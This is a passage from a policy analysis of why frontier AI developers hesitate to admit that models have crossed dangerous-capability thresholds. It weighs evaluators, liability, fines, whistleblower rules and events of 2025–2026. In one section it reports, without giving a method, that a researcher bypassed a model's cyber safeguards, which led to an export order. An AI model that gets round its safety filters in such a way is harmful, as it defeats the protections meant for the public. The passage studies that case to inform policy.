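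Whoever writes the test has much of the power that the proposal would take from the developer. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's federal plan, under which CAISI would work with developers on ways to measure self-improvement and use measurements the developers supply. She accepts that CAISI needs the developers' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final say over them.

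### Choosing a lenient evaluator

If developers choose their evaluators, they may choose the ones least likely to find that a threshold has been crossed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by Hashim, expects auditors under Anthropic's draft bill to compete by making their audits as cheap and undemanding as they can. The bill would let evaluators certify themselves and would not allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them.

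A developer choosing an evaluator would probably care much less about price than about leniency. Suppose a strict evaluator has a 90% chance of finding a crossing and a lenient one has a 60% chance. If the finding is binding, hiring the lenient one saves the developer 0.3 × $150 million = $45 million on average. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million, so the developer would prefer the lenient evaluator even if the strict one charged nothing.

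The draft bill would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This would rule out a bonus for a favourable finding, but an evaluator that reports that a threshold has been crossed may still lose the next contract. A common fund would not solve this problem if developers still chose who received the money.

Anthropic's June framework contains a stronger remedy. An agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. Since developers would not choose their evaluators, they could not avoid strict ones, and evaluators could not win work by being lenient. The framework also suggests licences, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before evaluators take jobs with developers. But Anthropic presents most of these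 measures as options, and the October draft dropped licensing.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced in July 2026, would set national standards for independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim prefers it to Anthropic's draft partly because of its requirements for evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would go further and create an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. They would also require AAL-3 audits to be funded by someone other than the company being audited.

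### Secrets and delays

An evaluator with deep access could leak valuable information. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design, and that a record of successful attacks on its filters would help criminals. An evaluator that works for several developers might also accidentally pass on one company's methods to another, but working for several developers lets it compare their models by the same standard.

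Companies in other industries already manage similar risks by letting auditors read documents in secure rooms, giving them temporary accounts and recording what they open. An AI developer can let an evaluator run advanced tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's own machines. More elaborate methods would hide the model from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, though only on small models not in commercial use.

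Thorough evaluation also takes time. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests but not design new ones or repeat those that failed. But a four-week evaluation would take up roughly a third of the time between releases such as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which were about three months apart. The developer might also change the model during the evaluation, so that the findings describe a version nobody will use.

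A company would lose less business to rivals (L) from a delay that applied to every developer than from one that applied only to a company that admitted a danger. Evaluators could also start earlier if they already monitored the company, as they would under AAL-3, so they would not have to learn everything in the last few weeks. OpenAI would require a new evaluation only when an updated model passed set thresholds, so minor releases would not need one.

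OpenAI also proposes a legal deadline for CAISI. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. A developer could also benefit from answering questions slowly, unless the law paused the countdown while CAISI waited for a reply.

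### Finding enough qualified people

Khan doubts that enough organisations are qualified to audit frontier AI. Certifying private assessors makes sense when there is too much work for the government, but there are only about five frontier developers. She thinks government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent, since the companies they assessed would not be paying them. They would also have easier access to the classified information that some tests require.

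Hiring is probably a bigger obstacle than funding, because AI companies can pay far more than an agency can. Many of the best candidates will have worked for those companies and may want to return, so an agency would need rules about which cases they could handle and when they could go back. As for funding, if an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, auditing five developers would cost $25 million, a quarter of the roughly $100 million a year that Khan says a draft House bill implied for CAISI.

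A shortage of evaluators would matter less if the law at first gave outside bodies only a few of the most important decisions. A government team could decide whether models had crossed the biological threshold, for which tests already exist, while private evaluators continued to review the rest of each developer's risk report. The team could also judge the threshold for automated research once it had a workable way to measure that capability.

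### Government discretion

An agency with the power to judge what a model is capable of might use it against a company the government dislikes. Amodei therefore wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's framework includes clauses on "consistent treatment" and "cabined discretion", and also suggests that lawmakers could require the agency to seek any remedy in court. In an emergency, temporary restrictions could take effect at once and lapse if a court did not uphold them.

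The October draft relied heavily on the courts, which Hashim attributes to Anthropic's experience as the target of what he calls a "capricious executive branch". Critics thought the draft protected developers too well. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving it available. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the bill's restrictions on state law and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

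A narrower power would be less open to abuse. If crossing CB-1 automatically required the same filters, customer checks and security from every developer, officials could not choose a harsher remedy for a company they disliked. They could still misread the evidence, so the company would need a quick appeal to a court or a second evaluator. The safeguards would stay in force during the appeal, because otherwise a developer could avoid them for months by contesting the finding. But fixed remedies can go out of date. Hashim criticises the October draft because only Congress could have strengthened its rules, and a list of safeguards written into a statute would have the same weakness unless an agency could update it for all developers at once.

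## The case against making admissions cheaper

Even if an outside body made the threshold finding, crossing the threshold would still cost the developer money. Some critics think it should, and would rather penalize false denials more heavily than make admissions cheaper. Others doubt that admissions cost much, worry about what an admission reveals to rivals, or think the problem is the yes-or-no threshold itself.

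### Making dangerous products expensive to sell

In a commentary on an earlier California bill, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) argues that it would be fair to make developers "pay for the harm they cause and the risks they generate". Companies overproduce goods whose dangers fall on other people. On this view, cutting the cost of an admission subsidises a dangerous product.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. It would impose strict liability, which means a developer would have to pay for the harm its model caused, however careful the developer had been and whatever it had known. The bill covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and are capable of causing a catastrophe. The harm must include at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries,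 more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its model had acted unexpectedly, or use a contract to pass liability to a customer. In its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the group argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence.

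If liability doesn't depend on what the developer knew, an admission adds little to a lawsuit. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of a $1 billion disaster, claimants won 40% of the time if the developer had stayed silent and 70% if it had admitted the danger. Under strict liability they might win 90% of the time in both cases, since the only remaining doubt would be whether the model caused the harm.

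| Rule | Expected damages if silent ($ million) | Expected damages after admitting | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Strict liability | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Full immunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strict liability therefore removes E (legal exposure) as completely as a safe harbor would, but victims gain compensation instead of losing it. In practice, a little of E would remain. The bill leaves negligence claims in place, so claimants could still cite an admission when seeking punitive damages, and existing rules would still apply to smaller disasters. If a developer publishes its model's weights, the bill covers only "reasonably foreseeable" harm, and an admission helps prove that harm was foreseeable. Under a companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), liability depends on whether a model is defective, which an admission might also help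 to show.

Until a legislature passes such a law, the campaign for strict liability could make admissions more expensive. Claimants would have to persuade a court that building frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite. Deven Desai, a business law professor, argues in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that the industry's own admissions would strengthen the claimants' case, and points to the pages of risks in Anthropic's stock market filing. Congress is also moving towards more liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push in the Senate for civil and criminal liability.

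Removing E would not be enough to make the developer in the example honest. An honest developer would then owe victims the same damages as a dishonest one, so the damages would no longer discourage lying. Admitting would cost 120 and denying 50, the same gap of 70 as under immunity.

Strict liability could narrow the gap by giving developers a reason to install safeguards voluntarily. If safeguards halve the chance of disaster, they save the developer $45 million in expected damages, slightly more than the $40 million they cost. Under negligence law, they would save a silent developer only $20 million. Rivals would face the same liability, and if they installed safeguards too, customers could not switch to a less restricted product. The only remaining cost of admitting would then be the $20 million from government action, compared with $50 million for denying. But these figures assume a 10%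 chance of disaster. A company that puts the chance at 1% would expect to save only $4.5 million. Strict liability is also a weaker deterrent when a disaster would be so large that the developer could not pay for it.

### Raising the price of a false denial

Critics who want admissions to stay expensive therefore need other ways to punish dishonesty. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Lawmakers added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to a California Assembly analysis. At a 20% chance of exposure, a $1 million fine adds $200,000 to the expected cost of a false denial, far less than the $70 million gap in the example.

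A fine of just over $350 million would close it. That is about 1.2% of revenue for a company with $30 billion in annual revenue. In its June framework, Anthropic suggests scaling fines to global revenue when developers fail to test their models, publish a safety framework or report incidents. Lawmakers could use the same scale for false statements.

Whistleblowers raise the chance of exposure, p. The Future of Life Institute (2024) had already recommended stronger protection for them alongside strict liability. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law now protects any employee from retaliation for telling the authorities about a statement they reasonably believe is materially false and concerns their company's safety framework. Suppose 200 employees have read the evidence behind a false denial, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it. The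 chance that at least one reports it is about 18%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to one in 400, the chance of at least one report rises to 39%, enough to make admitting cheaper in the original example.

But the law's protection for whistleblowers has gaps. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages. The law doesn't cover contractors, who do much of the testing at some companies. Anthropic's framework would cover contractors and prohibit contracts that stop people from reporting.

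Harsh penalties may also encourage silence. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argues that companies will avoid discussing catastrophic risk if they can be punished for what they say. Another replies that the penalty does more good than harm as long as the law also makes companies disclose the risks in detail. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, but they can still stay silent in interviews and blog posts.

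A more basic reply is that companies should face consequences for the danger of their models rather than for admitting it. If two companies sell equally dangerous models and only one says so, only the honest one loses customers to its rival (L) and attracts government action (G). Wanting dangerous products to be expensive is a good reason to oppose immunity, but not to oppose requiring the same safeguards of both companies, since the dishonest one would then have to pay for them too.

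### Danger as advertising

Developers might also need no help admitting dangerous capabilities, because such admissions attract business. When Anthropic restricted its first Mythos-class model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it announced that the model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed the June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models, but said that the company had fed public anxiety by calling Mythos too dangerous to release and that regulators should cut through the "hype". It did not accuse Anthropic of advertising, and it added that rivals were already catching up.

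If a warning brought in $80 million of new business, the cost of admitting in the example would fall from $150 million to $70 million, which is less than the $80 million cost of denying. Reducing the cost further would then mostly reward companies for what they already do, and might tempt them to exaggerate the danger.

Holding a model back is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because a company with a mediocre model loses little by not selling it. Evidence that outsiders can check is more convincing. Anthropic privately sent details of unpatched flaws to the people who maintain the affected software, and they can confirm whether the flaws exist. The April warning was therefore more than a boast. But Anthropic also published benchmark results with it, which are more useful to customers than to anyone repairing software.

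An admission about biological weapons is a poorer advertisement than one about hacking. Security teams will pay for a model that is good at finding security flaws, but few customers want help making a pathogen, and the filters that follow such an admission drive biologists away. A company that reports its findings confidentially to a regulator and accepts the safeguards is probably not seeking publicity.

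A warning can be both true and good for business. But the publicity is worth most to the first company that reaches an impressive capability. The fifth gains little from announcing it and still has to pay for safeguards. Saying "We can no longer rule it out" also has little publicity value, and false denials are most likely when results are ambiguous like this. EFF's point that rivals are catching up shows that it was unfair to single out one company, but it doesn't show that the capability was harmless.

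### What an admission tells rivals

Both customers and competitors read a developer's warnings. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models how this can raise or lower the risk of a disaster. The model is about two states racing to build a dangerous technology, but the same logic could apply to companies.

Each state starts with a research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The state that performs better is more likely to win, and the race's "decisiveness", m, determines how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 73% chance if m is 10. The winner uses the technology, and a disaster that ruins both states follows with probability 1 − s. A safe victory is worth 1 to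 the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η measures the enmity between them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions:

- **No information:** Neither state knows even its own capability. Since neither can tell whether cutting corners would help, both are cautious.
- **Private information:** Each state knows only its own capability. Strong states can afford to be safe, while weak ones gamble. This is never safer than having no information.
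- **Public information:** Each state knows both capabilities, and the risk depends on the gap. States that are far apart compete less, while states that are close together cut corners.

When even the smallest lead decides the race, the leader's safety level equals the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9 and the gap is 0.09, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. That chance falls to 50% at a gap of 0.45 and to zero at 0.9 or more. In one simulation, averaged over all possible gaps, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer when m is lower.

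During the Cold War, the United States sped up in response to both a real Soviet capability and an exaggerated one. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States saw that the two countries had similar capabilities and hurried its own satellite programme. The Soviet Union also exaggerated its missile production to discourage the United States from competing. The Americans could not check the claim, believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. An AI company that exaggerates a capability for publicity could provoke its rivals in the same way.

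Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when a new technology refines an existing one, as much of frontier AI does. Leading developers are also close together, so the researchers' model gives some reason to worry about publishing findings. But a threshold finding is only a rough guide to capability, and once a model is on sale, competitors can test it themselves. They learn most from an admission about a model that the developer uses only internally. Keeping such models secret is also dangerous, because Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain mutual restraint.

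Ding directly models the decision to warn. A laboratory that finds proof of a danger can publish it, which lets defenders reduce the risk of an accident. The laboratory does not disclose in the warning how advanced it is, but advanced laboratories find dangers more often, so a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they are more likely to stay silent. The table shows Ding's illustrative results for laboratories that have found a danger, with a smaller and a larger reward for reporting it.

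| | Smaller reward | Larger reward | Smaller reward, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk (percentage points) | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

In this model, the larger reward produces more warnings but makes an accident more likely, which is an argument against rewarding public admissions. Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk, because a laboratory that cares about accidents gives a warning only when the benefit to defenders outweighs the danger from a faster rival.

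The argument is much weaker against confidential admissions. When advanced laboratories can report privately, more of them do, and the rival has less reason to react to public warnings. California already has a confidential channel. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the office must restrict access to them. The rival Ding describes is also free to speed up, but if one company's admission brought the same safeguards into force for its competitors, they would face new limits as soon as they learned the news. Even after a confidential report, though, new safeguards for everyone would reveal that somebody had crossed the threshold.

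### Replacing the threshold with a graded report

Under a yes-or-no threshold, all of a developer's obligations begin at a single point, so a small change in how the company reads its results can be worth $150 million. Anthropic similarly complained that its own early policy gave it a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. Its June framework calls for risk reports every six months, which would describe capabilities and remaining risk without requiring a yes-or-no finding on capability. A more modest change, which California's law allows, is for developers to divide their thresholds into several tiers.

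Suppose a ten-step scale replaced the threshold, with each step adding 15 to the developer's costs. Understating the danger by one step would then save 15 instead of 150. But a fair penalty would shrink too, perhaps from 400 to 40, so the developer would still gain by lying whenever the chance of exposure was below 37.5% (15 ÷ 40). A one-step lie is probably much less likely to be exposed than a larger one, because reasonable people could disagree about a single step.

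If the chance of exposure rises by 10 percentage points with each step of understatement, a developer gains 11 on average by understating the danger by one step, 14 by two steps and 9 by three, so it would choose two. A graduated scale therefore gives almost every company a reason to lie, not mainly those near a single threshold, although the lies are smaller. A regulator that knew this could add two steps to every report, but it would then treat honest companies' models as more dangerous than they are.

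Vague wording makes the problem worse. If a company calls a risk "low to moderate", nobody can easily prove the statement false, and the good-faith exception would protect most companies that chose the milder word. Numbers, such as the share of novices who completed a dangerous task with the model's help, are harder to distort. Anthropic would also require reports to give readers enough information to reach much the same conclusion about the risk as they would with all of the company's information.

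A developer can tighten some safeguards gradually as the danger grows, such as by widening its filters or vetting more customers. But releasing a model is a yes-or-no decision, and so is a regulator's decision to intervene. If an agency could act only on a "significant" risk, as in one version of Anthropic's framework, a company would have the same reason to keep that word out of its report as it once had to deny crossing a threshold.

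## Which costs recent admissions carried

Common rules, shared safeguards and safe harbors are each meant to reduce a different cost that may keep developers quiet: lost business (L), the expense of safeguards (S) and lawsuits (E), respectively. Government action (G) may be a fourth. Anthropic and OpenAI have made a few public admissions since May 2025, and what happened afterwards gives some idea of which costs are real.

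### Precautionary findings in 2025

Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the company had to add the stronger safeguards and check that the model did not need even stricter ones. An ambiguous result, which usually helps a developer deny a capability, therefore required Anthropic to add safeguards.

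S was the only clearly visible cost. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had managed the measures alone and at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Any loss of customers because of the filters is hard to see in the company's sales. Revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the same quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It might have risen faster without the filters, but they did not cripple the business. No lawsuit or government order appears to have followed the announcement.

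Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, which would have reduced L. This mostly failed. Some companies installed similar filters, but Anthropic's own uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A rule that binds every developer when one makes an admission would face the same difficulty, since rivals could object that "we can't rule it out" proves little.

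OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, as "High" in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. The two companies were following different policies, and no law required either to act. But once both had restricted the same subject, a customer annoyed by one company's biology filter had less reason to switch to the other.

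Neither case suggests that a safe harbor was necessary. Both fit the theory behind shared safeguards, that a company unsure whether its model is dangerous will treat it as dangerous if it can manage the consequences. But each company already had protections ready, so the cases don't show how a smaller developer without them would have behaved.

### The export order of June 2026

A year later, the government took much more severe action against Anthropic. The company had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April and launched two successors in June, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a narrower group. On June 12, a few days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals. The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*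 (2026). Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that the company had switched both models off for everyone because it could not easily sort its users by nationality. Its older models stayed available.

Two weeks later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. General access returned around July 1. By then Anthropic had added a cybersecurity filter, which also interrupted harmless coding work.

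Officials published neither the order nor their reasons, according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, so nobody outside the government can say for certain why it acted. People have suggested four explanations.

**The best-supported explanation is a way around the filters.** *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards that might help with cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Anthropic did not deny that the bypass existed. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, it called the problem narrow, said that models already on the market posed the same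 risk, and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Lutnick's later letter fits this explanation, because he justified partly restoring access by saying that "appropriate safeguards are in place".

**Fear of Chinese access.** Fear of Chinese access could explain an order against foreigners, and the Commerce Department regularly uses similar private letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. An analysis in Lawfare, which covers national security law, concludes that officials wanted to control answers that could help an adversary mount cyberattacks. But the order also shut out close allies, some of whom were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling" given that the same administration was willing to loosen controls on advanced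 chips for China, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Concern about China may have made officials take the bypass more seriously, but there is little public evidence that it was the deciding reason for the order.

**Political hostility.** The government may have acted partly out of hostility to Anthropic. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and the government never explained why it singled out one company if other models had the same weakness. But the complaint came from Amazon, not a political opponent, and the government began to relax the order within two weeks. Hostility might explain the order's unprecedented breadth better than it explains the decision to act.

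**Anthropic's own warnings.** The *Financial Times* counted words about risk, regulation and restriction in official statements, social media posts and articles by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives, in an article that also ran in Ars Technica as *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). In 2026, Anthropic used such words 5 times per 1,000 words, against 0.6 for OpenAI. Anthropic used "risk" 336 times and OpenAI used it 30 times. Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay that called the evidence of AI's risks "undeniable" and gave Mythos as the main example. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, blamed the ban on Amodei's "fear-mongering".

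The word counts show that Anthropic talks about danger more than OpenAI does, but not that officials acted because of it. No ban followed the gloomiest item in the sample, which dated from April 2025, and Anthropic's use of such language had roughly halved since 2023. David Sacks, formerly the government's leading AI adviser, complained of too little alarm, claiming that Anthropic had forced the government to act by downplaying a trusted partner's concerns about the safeguards. The warnings could still have mattered indirectly, since an official who has heard for months that a model is dangerous will worry more about a weakness in its filters.

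### How much the order reveals about government action

The order did not rest on a finding that the model had crossed a capability threshold. None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns hacking, and officials were reportedly alarmed by a failed safeguard rather than a new capability. The case shows that the government can take a model off the market within hours, and may do this to one company while leaving its competitors alone. But it is not evidence that a formal admission would provoke such a response, and the biological findings of 2025 did not provoke one.

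The direct loss is hard to see in Anthropic's accounts. The models were off for 19 days, almost all in the second quarter. According to Rijo's figures, revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and $11.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves $4.7 billion for the first. Revenue therefore more than doubled in the quarter of the ban. The two models had been on sale for only a few days before the ban, so they had little established business to lose.

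Some of the damage was slower. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation that relies on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Foreign customers who agree may prefer a less capable supplier in their own country. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that this could hurt every American developer, because OpenAI's valuation also depends on customers abroad.

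G also turned into S and L. The extra filter annoyed programmers, and Anthropic's new 30-day retention of customers' traffic may also have cost it sales. The company's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered this poor compared with OpenAI's progress. His reasons include the data retention terms, customers' dislike of several Claude models, a strong rival product and possibly the season. Nobody has separated these effects, but this is the closest the 2026 record comes to evidence that a safeguard sent business to a competitor.

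Other companies may learn the wrong lesson from the episode and say less about danger. An executive who believes LeCun's explanation has a reason to do so, whether or not the explanation is right. The government action that developers expect deters them from admitting danger, and because the order was secret, they could expect almost anything.

A safe harbor would not have helped Anthropic, because it limits private lawsuits, not orders from the Commerce Department. A duty to treat equivalent models alike might have helped. If Anthropic was right that the weakness was common, officials would have had to restrict the other models too or restrict none. An outside body could have tried the bypass on several companies' models and published the results, but officials had no such procedure. The executive order on AI that President Trump had signed earlier in June gave the government no means of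 stopping a release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). That left export law, which Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it cut off allies just when they were supposed to be using the models to defend themselves.

### Three versions of a share-offering document

The most formal admission so far appeared in the paperwork for Anthropic's initial public offering. According to a summary on the investment site Webull, the company had reported in August that its models did not meet its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than before because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. It then described the matter differently in three filings within about two weeks. The table draws on Rijo and on a comparison in Zinner's *Derived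 from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

| Date | Whether Anthropic would notice faster progress | Whether it had met the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | It "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterwards | No warning that it was about to |
| November 2 | It had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | It "may imminently meet" the definition, but had designated no current model as exceeding the threshold |
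| November 10 | As on November 2 | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

The last version is based on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, not on anything Anthropic had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic wrote in the technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because, under the policy, an expected doubling in the pace of progress is enough.

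Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination, so a reader who doesn't study the risk factors in share documents could easily have missed it. That may have been deliberate, but American law also limits what a company can say to promote itself while it is registering shares.

### What the November determination required

The duties were fairly light, and the policy does not require Anthropic to stop work. Besides logging its AI development and searching the logs for threats, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research and systematically check how its models behave. It also wants its own staff to become better at finding ways around its filters than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined.

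Some of the stricter duties may not apply yet, because Anthropic declared the research threshold met without naming a model that had crossed it. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed that threshold. An outsider must review a risk report that covers such a model if the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's promises to delay when it is ahead of its competitors, or when all of the developers, including Anthropic, are being careful, also depend on such a model existing or being imminent. The company says it is still "evaluating the implications". On December 2, it still listed the July version of the policy as current, so it had not rewritten the duties in response to the declaration.

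The determination would have been much more damaging to Anthropic a year earlier, when the company was still promising to pause if its protections were inadequate. An executive defended dropping this promise by saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic thus admitted to meeting its most serious threshold only after dropping the promise, as one would expect if S and L had been the obstacles. But the company may also have had nothing to admit before, since its research was speeding up throughout the year.

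If the determination led to the pause in general releases reported on November 30, L was larger than you would expect from the policy alone, but the order of events isn't enough to tell whether it did.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days before the admission, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information "could accelerate other AI developers". Announcing the conclusion gave rivals little, but publishing the reasons for it might have helped them catch up. Zinner notes that the redactions include forecasts for future models, and the determination depends on forecasts.

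### How investors reacted

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contained the admission, offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. At the top price, the sale would have raised $64 billion, or $74 billion if the banks running it had bought all their optional shares. The sale took place nine days later and raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The admission did not put off investors who had read it or whose advisers had.

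Some shareholders may have welcomed the admission. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. A shareholder would therefore read an announcement that AI will soon double the pace of research as good news about future sales. Nobody would read a finding about biological weapons that way. The two kinds of threshold have such different commercial consequences that if admitting one does a company little harm, that is poor evidence about the effect of admitting the other.

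The company's reputation suffered somewhat. The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement criticising the risks Anthropic was taking, and more than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24. Hiscott and Hendrycks also report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. A claimant in such a case could quote the November filing to show that a developer expected its research to accelerate, so E may yet be the largest cost of this admission.

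### Whether securities law prompted the admission

For years, Anthropic has discussed the dangers of AI in essays and policies, where a misjudgment has few consequences. The State of AI, a news site, argues that in a share-offering document, the same words become statements to investors for which the company is legally liable.

Two rules make that liability unusually strict. First, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if the registration document misstated an important fact, or omitted one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Investors need not prove that the company was careless or meant to deceive them. They can generally recover the fall in the shares below the offering price, unless the company shows that something else caused it. Second, although Congress has protected many forecasts from private lawsuits since 1995, it excluded those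 made in connection with an initial public offering. Courts may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings.

A vague warning can itself mislead. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because Alphabet had described a kind of risk as only possible when it had already materialised. In its first change of wording, Anthropic went from saying that it might fail to notice an acceleration to saying that it had failed to notice one before. A lawyer with such rulings in mind would make that sort of correction. By the same logic, "may imminently meet" would have become legally risky as soon as the company decided that it had met the threshold.

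These sums are far larger than the penalties in AI safety laws. If an omission caused the shares to fall 5% below the offering price, buyers of $81 billion of shares would have lost about $4 billion. At a 20% chance of exposure, that adds $810 million to the expected cost of keeping quiet. At the same chance, California's fine for a false statement adds at most $200,000. This supports the critics who would leave admissions costly and punish false denials instead, because existing law can already make F very large.

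But the calculation assumes that investors would have been hurt. If they regard faster research as good news, the shares might have risen when the truth came out, leaving no loss to recover. Buyers would be more likely to lose money if the late disclosure brought a government order or a halt to releases. An admission can also create liability. If the expected doubling never arrives, a shareholder could argue that the company oversold its prospects, and the statutory protection for forecasts would not apply. Securities law therefore favours an admission only when it is accurate.

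The timing fits more than one explanation. Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft of its registration document on June 1. The public version of October 26 did not mention imminently meeting the threshold, although Anthropic already knew that investors would rely on the text. Mowshowitz thought this version played down the danger "quite a lot", so the prospect of liability had not made the company very candid by then. But liability under Section 11 depends on the text as it stands when the registration takes effect, so a company has the strongest reason to correct it in the last days before a sale. In the same two weeks, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by July 15, and Anthropic finished a new model. Liability, the review, the new model or the company's own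 data could each have led to the determination.

Even if the share sale did prompt the admission, the effect would be hard to repeat, because a company has only one initial public offering. Afterwards, it must report regularly to investors, but the fraud rules that matter most then generally require proof of intent or recklessness, and the legal protection for forecasts becomes available. Developers that never sell shares to the public would face even less pressure.

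### The developers missing from the record

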